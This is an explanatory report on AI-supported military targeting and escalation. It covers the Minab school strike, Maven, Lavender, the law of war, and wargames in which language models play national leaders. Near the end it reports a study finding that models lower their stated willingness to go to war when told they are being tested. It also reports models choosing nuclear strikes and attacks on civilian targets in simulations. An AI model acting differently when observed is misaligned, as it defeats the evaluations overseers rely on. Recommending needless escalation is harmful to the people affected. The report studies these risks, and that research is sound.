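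Making people judge the evidence before they see the machine's answer is one way to force an independent check. The aircraft-spotting surveys did this in every round, which may have made people harder to mislead than an analyst who first sees an image with a yellow box on it. The 3.9 percent figure for cadets could therefore understate the problem in a headquarters where analysts see the software's label first. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and showing half the cadets the advice before they answer.

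A second reviewer helps most when they use different information from the first. If two reviewers each miss one bad target in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad target in a hundred will get past both. If the second accepts the first one's conclusion, one in ten will still get through. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached this view independently.

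All of these checks take time. At the XVIII Airborne Corps' hoped-for rate of one decision every 72 seconds per person, an analyst who studied an image for 20 seconds before seeing the label would have 52 seconds for the rest of the decision. The Patriot crew had about a minute in total. When a crew has that little time, most of the useful checking has to happen before the alarm, when someone loads the right codes and plans a route that keeps returning aircraft away from the battery's missiles.

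## Did human approval stop wrong targets in Iran and Gaza?

Human approval did not stop American forces from hitting a primary school on the first day of the 2026 war on Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and American records still listed it as a military site about ten years after it was fenced off. In Gaza, an Israeli intelligence officer described approving targets in about 20 seconds each, though Israel's military says its analysts examine every target independently. Neither military has published how often its targets turn out to be wrong, so it is hard to tell whether AI made such mistakes more likely.

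### The strike on Minab

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on 28 February, a school day in Iran, and staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab phoned parents to collect their children. The Associated Press reported that one father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound, which the school shared with an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base.

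Counts of the dead differ. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a figure of at least 156 from the investigative outlet Drop Site News. Airwars spent months matching names and identified 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Some reports say Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, but AP gives 168 as state media's figure for everyone killed, so the higher total may be a misreading.

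Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Officials told Bloomberg that there were two, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts three. By its account, the principal moved the children to a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the next missile hit that room. If so, someone might have had time to call off the rest of the attack. But AP places the phone calls before the first explosion, and witnesses quoted by WBOI describe blasts in quick succession. If the missiles arrived seconds apart, any human check had to come before launch.

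### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite pictures show that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the building from the base, according to The New York Times (2026). The nearby watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. A painted sports field and blue and pink walls came later.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times (2026), reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's remarks went into a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to set the missile's coordinates.

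The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with a commercial image from 2018 that already shows a football pitch beside brightly painted walls. Either the military's images were older than the commercial one, or the people who looked at them did not recognise a school.

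In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists used to take hours, but officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes.

Several checks could still have caught the mistake. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with recent imagery. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm could have mapped the area, but Hegseth's cuts had reduced it from ten people to one, and it did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The no-strike list was another safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that the cuts stopped the office's work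 on updating the list, which he said was already out of date.

CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

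### What rests on unnamed sources

Public evidence shows that the building was a working school and that American forces almost certainly hit it. Video shows a Tomahawk missile striking the base next door, experts found that fragments from the site matched a Tomahawk, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. A United Nations fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although President Trump told Fox News in July that old intelligence or a mistake might have caused the strike.

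Almost everything reported about how the target passed through the American system comes from anonymous sources. The claim about outdated data has the strongest support. The New York Times, AP, CNN and Bloomberg all reported it, and two people confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably due to an intelligence error. These outlets may have shared some sources, however. The claim that commanders bypassed warnings rests on CNN's sources, and the claim that staff relied too much on Maven rests on the officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

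The UN mission gave a different account. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it found that American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it. Both accounts could be true if a report about the commander moved an old, wrongly labelled target up the list. It matters whether that report or the existing target listing prompted the strike, because a tip about one man can go out of date within hours, while a school building can be checked months ahead.

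The Pentagon's final investigation report could answer such questions, but it had apparently not been released by early December 2026. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a version in April, and Central Command has held it since. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers meant to delay it until after the midterms at the earliest. The House draft of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that period would not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

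### Three explanations for Minab

The simplest explanation for the school strike in Iran is a database error that could have happened without AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the base at Minab had probably been on a list for years. A similar error occurred in 1999, when the CIA, working from outdated maps, told the military that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people.

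Another explanation is that commanders put speed ahead of checking, which the reports of bypassed warnings and a compressed schedule support. Haste in February 2026 could explain why nobody caught the error, but not how it arose, because the analyst's remarks had been in the wrong system since 2019.

The case against AI-supported targeting is that Maven made an old label look recently checked. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times, but nobody has explained why they expected this. An analyst who believes that the software checks dates will assume that intelligence is current if no warning appears, which can lead to an error of omission. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to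 Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. If so, a software check that the military lacked when it went to war could have helped to prevent the strike.

The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg partly conflict. In CNN's account, people overrode the system's warnings, while the officials in Bloomberg's account describe people waiting for a warning from Maven. The warnings may have appeared in one program and not in another, or senior commanders may have dismissed them before the staff using Maven saw the target.

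Investigators could tell these explanations apart from the system's logs, which should show what date and label appeared on the approver's screen, whether an alert came up, and who dismissed it. The number of alerts also matters, because if the platform flagged 800 of the 1,000 first-day targets as out of date, dismissing the alert would have become routine, and it would not have helped anyone find the one building that had become a school. Ignoring the alerts is much harder to excuse if the platform flagged only 30 targets.

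An old copy of the target list would help to show what Maven contributed. If planners had already chosen the site for an opening attack before they used Maven, the software probably only repeated their mistake. If Maven moved the site up from a long list of minor ones, its ranking made the strike more likely. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Researchers could also run an experiment in which experienced staff review the same file, some with Maven and some without, some in an hour and some in a week, and compare how many in each group notice the playground.

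### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used AI to propose targets in Gaza on a much larger scale. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to strike. Another, Lavender, scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, where the air force used to produce 50 a year. That is a 730-fold increase in the rate of proposals for people to check.

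Most of the public evidence about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 percent correct. Officers then received broad permission to use the lists. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a "stamp of approval".

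Those 20 seconds were reportedly used mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups' fighters are men. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a man using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and the reported check would have missed every man among them. Nobody has published how many of the wrongly marked people Israel attacked.

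The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions set by international law and Israeli orders. The officers' account and the military's description of its rules could both be accurate if staff under pressure did not follow the rules. Israel could largely settle the matter by releasing the times of approvals and the share of recommendations that analysts rejected. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten and analysts rejected one recommendation in a thousand, for example, their review caught at most 1% of the errors.

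In December 2024 The Washington Post published a longer account that focused more on the thresholds commanders set. It described arguments inside the Israeli military about the quality of AI-generated intelligence. It also reported that commanders had required less human intelligence to back up a prediction than before, and had accepted more civilian deaths per strike than in earlier wars. The military told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

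An invented example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a commander accepts only people who score above 90, and the system marks 5,000 people, 4 percent of them wrongly, which makes 200 mistakes. If he lowers the threshold to 70, the system marks 20,000 people, 15 percent of them wrongly, which makes 3,000 mistakes. The software is the same, and an analyst with 20 seconds to check each person sees the same kind of screen in both cases, so the important human decision was the commander's earlier choice of threshold.

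This makes the claim that "the AI chose the targets" misleading, even if the officers' account is correct. But the software still contributed, because lowering a threshold adds thousands of names only if a machine has already scored the whole population, and staff working by hand could not have produced that many files to approve.

### What the law asks of the person who approves

The law of war places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, but it does not set a minimum time for approval. Three of these duties matter most here.

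Distinction means attacking only fighters, other people taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. The naval base met this test in 2026, but the school did not, regardless of its use in 2012. An attacker who is in doubt about a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, must presume it is civilian. These rules come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, although lawyers widely regard them as binding on every country.

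Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This comparison depends on the accuracy of the estimates. An officer who believes a building is an empty barracks expects no civilian deaths, so almost any military advantage seems enough. The officers who spoke to +972 said they could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. A fixed allowance like this could serve as an upper limit, with an officer still weighing each strike. If it replaces the weighing, nobody has considered whether killing this particular man justifies the expected harm to civilians.

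Precautions in an attack include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and cancelling the attack if it becomes clear that it is not. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A crew facing an incoming missile may have a minute to check, but the school was a fixed building on a list that staff had kept for years. If comparing a target with a recent satellite picture takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 31 analysts. According to The New York Times, American intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the military's regional headquarters.

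An approval can therefore be quick and lawful if other people have verified the target properly and the approver has good reason to rely on them. A slow approval can still be inadequate. At Minab, a lawyer who spent an hour on the file would have read the same outdated label as everyone else, and Just Security concludes that a legal review based on that label would not have exposed the error.

Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* places part of the duty to take precautions on those who set up the software. It argues that the software can flag old data and prompt further checks, so failing to configure it properly would itself breach that duty. This seems sensible when people make decisions in bulk, because whoever sets the age limit for data affects every target on the list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) adds that no targeting decision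 should rest solely on an automated recommendation. That rule would not have helped much at Minab, where analysts, lawyers and commanders were all supposed to review the target.

Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was a crime as well as a violation. American policy accepts an attack made in the reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. *When Intelligence Fails* argues that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, which a stale database does not show. It considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge because prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The UN mission found that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. It called this recklessness a war crime.

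CNN's account of the warnings would strengthen the case for recklessness but would not prove that anyone knew about the children. Commanders reportedly received alerts that their data was old, not that a building was a school. How much a commander should infer from such alerts depends partly on how often old data had proved wrong before.

### Wrong targets without AI

Slow human targeting also kills civilians. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a car through Kabul for about eight hours before a missile killed ten civilians, including seven children. The military had mistaken an aid worker for a member of Islamic State. In both this strike and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, people had far more than 20 seconds and still approved the wrong target.

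None of these cases gives an error rate. To conclude that AI made mistakes more frequent, researchers would need to know what share of the roughly 13,000 targets US forces struck in Iran were wrong, and the same share for an earlier campaign with similar targets and less software. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that civilian harm can become normal when armed forces use these systems habitually. The Minab strike is consistent with this warning but is not enough to establish a trend.

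A staff with a lower error rate could still make more mistakes if it strikes more targets. Suppose a slower staff gets one target in 500 wrong and strikes 100 a day, so it makes one mistake every five days on average. A staff with AI gets one in 1,000 wrong but strikes 1,000 a day, so it averages one mistake a day, five times as many. If both staffs worked through the same fixed list, the one with AI would make half as many mistakes. The total therefore depends on whether commanders use the software to finish a campaign sooner or to attack more places.

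The military's routine records may not be enough to measure this. The early stages of a damage assessment establish whether a weapon hit and damaged its intended target, so a strike that precisely destroys a wrongly labelled building can count as a success. A fuller review, in which DIA analysts re-examine all the imagery and intelligence, is better suited to finding such errors. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered one for Minab by early July, and a US official said the internal investigation was meant to replace it.

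## Would faster command make a crisis harder to contain?

Faster command would probably make a crisis harder to contain if two sides let machines respond to each other, or if it convinced leaders that they would lose their weapons if they waited. It could also help, because software that checks a warning in one minute instead of ten leaves a president nine more minutes to think. The evidence is limited, and much of it comes from tests in which language models play national leaders. The results depend so heavily on the rules of each test that they are a poor guide to how a human leader advised by a model would act.

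### Why waiting can help

In a war, a commander who sees a missile launcher reloading usually wants to destroy it before it leaves. In a crisis, the launcher is across a border and nobody has fired yet. It may be there for an exercise, as a warning or to prepare an attack, and the commander's government may find out which by waiting. Waiting also gives the other side a chance to withdraw the launcher without appearing to give in.

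Elbaum and Panter point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that leaders in a crisis often need to see it from the opponent's side, or slow things down until tempers cool. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Many advisers first favoured bombing the Soviet missile sites, but Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade, which gave Moscow time to back down.

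A crisis can grow without anyone wanting it to. Escalation is accidental when it starts with an event nobody intended, and inadvertent when one side acts on purpose but doesn't foresee how the other will take it (NDU Press, 2023). A missile launching because of a fault is an accident. A country escalates inadvertently if it scatters its launchers to protect them and its neighbour becomes convinced that it is about to fire. When events move faster, governments have less time to explain an accident or consider how the other side will see a precaution.

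Speed could also make a war harder to end. CNAS (2021) warns that if combat moved too fast for humans to control, leaders might lose control of escalation and find it harder to stop the fighting. A ceasefire works only if every unit receives the order and obeys it. The strikes on Oman that Iran blamed on isolated units were an example of this problem with human forces.

### How a small incident could grow

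A false alarm is most dangerous when someone acts on it before a second source of evidence is available. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from one continent to another. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch almost at once, but a ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, perhaps 15 minutes later. A staff that decides at minute 20 can check the satellite warning against the radar data, but a system built to respond at minute five would act before radar could reveal a satellite error.

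Two automated systems could also provoke each other. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at CNAS, calls this a "flash war", by analogy with stock-market flash crashes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he notes that nobody can intervene in share trading that happens in milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes.

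White describes a military equivalent in which a faulty sensor, or one that an enemy has fooled, leads one side's software to predict an attack with high confidence. The software strikes first, the other side's software responds, and both countries are fighting before their leaders know there is a crisis. If each system takes ten seconds to respond with a slightly stronger action, the two sides take 12 steps in two minutes, which is as long as an officer might need to read the first alert and find a superior.

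After 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a share if its price moves too fast, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law explains. Foreign Policy (2018) points out that battlefields have no such safeguard. An exchange can stop all buyers and sellers at once because they trade through it, but no authority can stop two armies at once. A country could fit a circuit breaker to its own systems, but it would risk leaving itself exposed if the enemy's systems kept firing. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas the exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades of 2010.

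White's remedy is to make restraint a system's automatic response to uncertainty, by having it go on standby or take a purely defensive step. A state can adopt this rule without its rival's agreement. Restraint carries little risk when the system guards an empty stretch of sea, but much more when it is the only protection for a crowded ship.

The comparison with markets suits some kinds of fighting better than others. A trading program can act thousands of times a second, whereas a missile takes minutes to arrive and a brigade takes hours to move. Where weapons are slow, people have time to step in even if the software doesn't pause for their approval. A flash war is more plausible in cyberattacks, jamming and short-range air defence, where the effects are almost immediate. It might then lead people to order the use of slower, more destructive weapons.

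Faster targeting can raise the pressure to strike first even when all the software works. Say a leader believes there is a probability q that the other side will attack. A war his own side starts would cost F, and a war the other side starts would cost S, which is higher because he would lose weapons before he could use them. If peace costs nothing, waiting costs qS on average and striking costs F for certain. By this crude reckoning he gains from striking first only if

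q > F / S

When targeting is slow, most launchers survive a first strike, so it matters less who starts. If a leader's expected loss is 50 from striking first (F) and 60 from being struck first (S), he would have to think an attack at least 83 percent likely before striking first made sense. If both sides have software that can find and hit most of the other's launchers within minutes, F might be 30 and S might be 100, which lowers the threshold to 30 percent. The other leader can make the same calculation. Each knows that the other has more reason to strike, so each raises his estimate of the probability of an attack (q), although neither wants a war.

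A similar fear leads militaries to buy such systems in peacetime. Rodriguez recalls that Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how America would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that made them badly but faster.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American attack would not begin with only five missiles. The satellite system was also new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered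 sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a machine's high-confidence warning by using knowledge the machine lacks, here an idea of how a nuclear war would start. It also shows the value of a procedure that left him a few minutes to think. People often cite the case as proof that a human in the loop prevents disaster, but nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on as real.

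One case can't show how often people catch false alarms. The crew of the Vincennes had correct data and still shot down an airliner. The record is also biased, because anyone studying nuclear false alarms lives in a world where none of them led to a nuclear war. Payne makes a similar point about the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which may look stronger than it is because no crisis has yet broken it.

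Rodriguez asks whether an AI system would have been flexible and wise enough to make Petrov's judgment. A simple program could have applied two of his reasons by lowering its confidence when an attack was oddly small or when radar did not confirm it. But programmers would have had to think of those rules beforehand, and the next false alarm might look nothing like this one. A modern language model could probably come up with the same reasons on its own, but nobody can be sure that it would do so in a real alert.

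### How faster analysis could give leaders more time

Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), at Sandia National Laboratories, suggest in a study of conflict in space that AI could strengthen deterrence by assessing threats faster and better in a crisis. If a missile will arrive in 30 minutes and staff spend ten of them comparing sensor readings, the leader has at most 20 minutes to decide. Software that does the comparison in one minute would leave up to 29. Better warning can also calm a crisis, because a government that can see its rival's bombers sitting empty on their runways has less reason to send its own into the air.

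A leader who knows that some of his weapons would survive an attack doesn't have to hurry to use them. Nuclear-armed submarines provide this assurance because an enemy can't destroy them first if it can't find them. In the formula, they bring S closer to F, since waiting no longer means losing the power to retaliate.

Russia's Status-6, an underwater nuclear drone described by RAND, is an extreme example of a weapon that relieves the pressure to launch quickly but makes an attack harder to stop afterwards. It would leave a submarine in the Arctic after an American first strike, cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and explode on the American coast. At that speed, a journey of 6,000 kilometres would take two and a half days. Communicating under water is difficult, so the drone needs a degree of autonomy, and a government that changed its mind might struggle to recall it.

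AI could also weaken a state's confidence that it can safely wait, by helping an enemy find its mobile launchers or submarines. The 2026 war on Iran gives some reassurance about launchers, since American intelligence thought that most of Iran's mobile launchers had survived it. A nuclear state with launchers hidden in tunnels could reasonably expect to keep enough of them to retaliate. But in a crisis its leaders would act on what they believed, and a rival's boasts about finding targets in seconds might persuade them that too few would survive.

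### A wargame with autonomous weapons

RAND researchers tested some of these ideas in a wargame set in a future Asia, where both sides had many autonomous systems. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, reported that the speed of these systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signalled resolve by giving their machines more freedom to act.

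Letting weapons fire without human approval is a risky way to signal resolve, because the government gives up some of its ability to respond to concessions. Warships sent to sea as a signal can be called back if the other side gets the message. The signal may also be interpreted by a machine. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, discussing the RAND game, notes that people will have to deter machines and machines will have to deter one another. A human captain may interpret an enemy ship's slow turn away as a peace offering, while software that measures only distance and speed still registers a warship within range.

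The game makes the mechanism believable but can't show how likely it is. The players were role-playing, and their reactions depended partly on what the organisers told them the machines would do. Wong and colleagues recommended more games with other scenarios, and more attention to the escalation risks of new weapons before armed forces use them.

### Language models as national leaders

Language models let researchers run many more war games because they don't need to bring officers together to play. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models from 2023 or earlier, ten times in each of three scenarios. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers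 scored every action, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear strike.

All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.21 percent of its actions, but because each game contained hundreds of actions, it averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per game.

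Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to see whether users could make it less aggressive. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and ended nuclear use. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 percent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But their game did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that surrendered everything would have had a very low score. If such a short instruction has this much effect, the model may also be more aggressive when a hurried officer leaves it out.

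*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, with those of teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same game. In the game, a new AI weapon misfires during a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait, causing casualties among Chinese militia crews. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less.

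All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon pick targets. More worryingly, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Surprisingly, telling the human teams that the AI weapon was accurate made no significant difference to their plans.

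### Nuclear crises with newer models

In Payne's 2026 simulations, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action from a ladder of 30 options. The action did not have to match the announced intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 percent of the time.

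The rules help to explain this, because whichever side took the stronger action gained territory and a big enough lead won the game. A leader who made a concession would therefore usually lose ground. Real leaders also have to consider voters, allies and their families, and they know that a nuclear exchange may destroy most of their country even if they win.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline fixed the turn on which the side that was behind would lose, but did not give GPT-5.2 less time to think. The result therefore suggests more about the danger of a side facing its last chance to avoid defeat than about the danger of hurried decisions. The games with deadlines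 also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The simulation also included accidents, which made some nuclear-level actions up to three steps stronger than the model had chosen. Only the side responsible knew it was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. A leader who plans to stop one step short of all-out nuclear war could therefore start one through a malfunction. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it was because an accident had raised a severe but more limited choice to the top of the ladder.

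*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' game to test whether language models respect the law of war. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 games, with six countries and 14 turns per game. At least one country attacked a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about 17 percent of Gemini's games, a third of GPT-4o's and 67 percent of LLaMA's. Such attacks were a small share of the models' actions, with LLaMA averaging 3.5 per game out of a possible 252. The game's menu of targets listed hospitals and refugee camps alongside airbases, which no lawful military staff would do. But the models' attacks tended to become more harmful as the games went on, so a test that stops after one answer could miss part of the problem.

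### One model, three different answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions instead of running a game. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were much more common. With threats included, the share of answers involving nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

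Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much harsher test. A model advised a nuclear power on the last move of a game. The opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 was also tested by Payne and Jensen, so comparing its results across the three tests shows how much the set-up matters.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
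|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five possible answers | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Up to 40 turns against a rival leader | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Last move, no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

The first two figures are not directly comparable, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. Even so, none of these tests is enough on its own to describe GPT-5.2 as cautious or reckless.

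Small changes in wording can matter almost as much. In the scenario where Touchent's adviser was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English, the model launched in 93 percent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

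*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) covers the newest models tested. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 21. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values, every model's rating dropped and the average fell to 7. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, but civilian casualties became the most important for 12 when it was added.

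If a model can detect that it is being tested, it might therefore act with more restraint in a military's tests before purchase than in a crisis. Companies have released more capable models since Chupilkin's experiment, and these results may not apply to them.

### From a simulated leader to a human with an adviser

In all these experiments the model decides by itself. In a real crisis it would more likely advise a person, so its effect would depend on how often that person followed the advice. Suppose leaders without AI would threaten nuclear force in 2 of 100 crises, and a model recommends the threat in 20 others. If leaders follow that advice one time in ten, the total rises from 2 to 4. If they follow it half the time, the total rises to 12. The tests measure only how often the model recommends the threat, and the experiments on automation bias do not show how often a president would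 follow that advice.

An adviser can also influence a leader without recommending anything. A summary that omits the other side's offer to talk, or a list of options that omits waiting, can narrow a decision before the leader sees it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related concern that defence planners could come to depend on recommendations that are unreliable in unusual conditions and whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

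Inconsistent advice is a separate problem. When Jensen and colleagues put each crisis question to a model five times, all five answers matched in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could consult the same software about the same crisis and bring their president opposite advice, each believing that careful analysis supported it. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, which might help a leader see that the question has no clear answer.

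A better experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis and randomly assign them to work without AI, with a cautious model or with an aggressive one. The researchers would compare what the officials decided and how long they took. They could also include a false alarm to test whether the software's speed gave officials more time to question the alarm or just led them to decide sooner.

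### Human control of nuclear weapons

When President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some version of this promise, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions were North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

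The promise is valuable because it rules out the simplest kind of nuclear flash war, in which software launches the missiles. But it covers only the last step. Before a president decides, people or software must detect a launch, judge whether it is real, estimate where the missiles will land and prepare response options. As RAND points out, an AI could advise people on escalation without being connected to the launchers. Petrov worked on the warning side, so a government could replace every officer in his position with software and still keep its promise. The Senate's draft defence bill leaves a similar gap, since it would let AI help choose nuclear targets.

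The Lima statement also does not cover conventional weapons that threaten nuclear ones. If an automated system attacked a warning satellite or a base that housed nuclear missiles, the other side might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. People would still control every nuclear weapon, but they would be deciding whether to use them in a crisis started by an automated attack.

Governments could extend the promise to warning systems, for example by agreeing that no alert will reach a leader as confirmed until a person has compared readings from two independent kinds of sensor. This would delay confirmation by a few minutes, which is less dangerous for a state with secure submarines than for one that fears losing its missiles on the ground. Governments would find it hard to check that a rival had kept such a promise, because outsiders could not easily tell an officer who examines the evidence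 from one who approves whatever the software reports.

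## Can a person keep real control at machine speed?

On the first day of the 2026 war on Iran, American forces struck targets at a pace of about 1,000 in 24 hours. A headquarters working at that pace has 86 seconds for each target if it reviews them one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock would have just over 14 minutes for each. These figures are only illustrative, because staff had vetted many of the targets beforehand and nobody has published how many people reviewed them.

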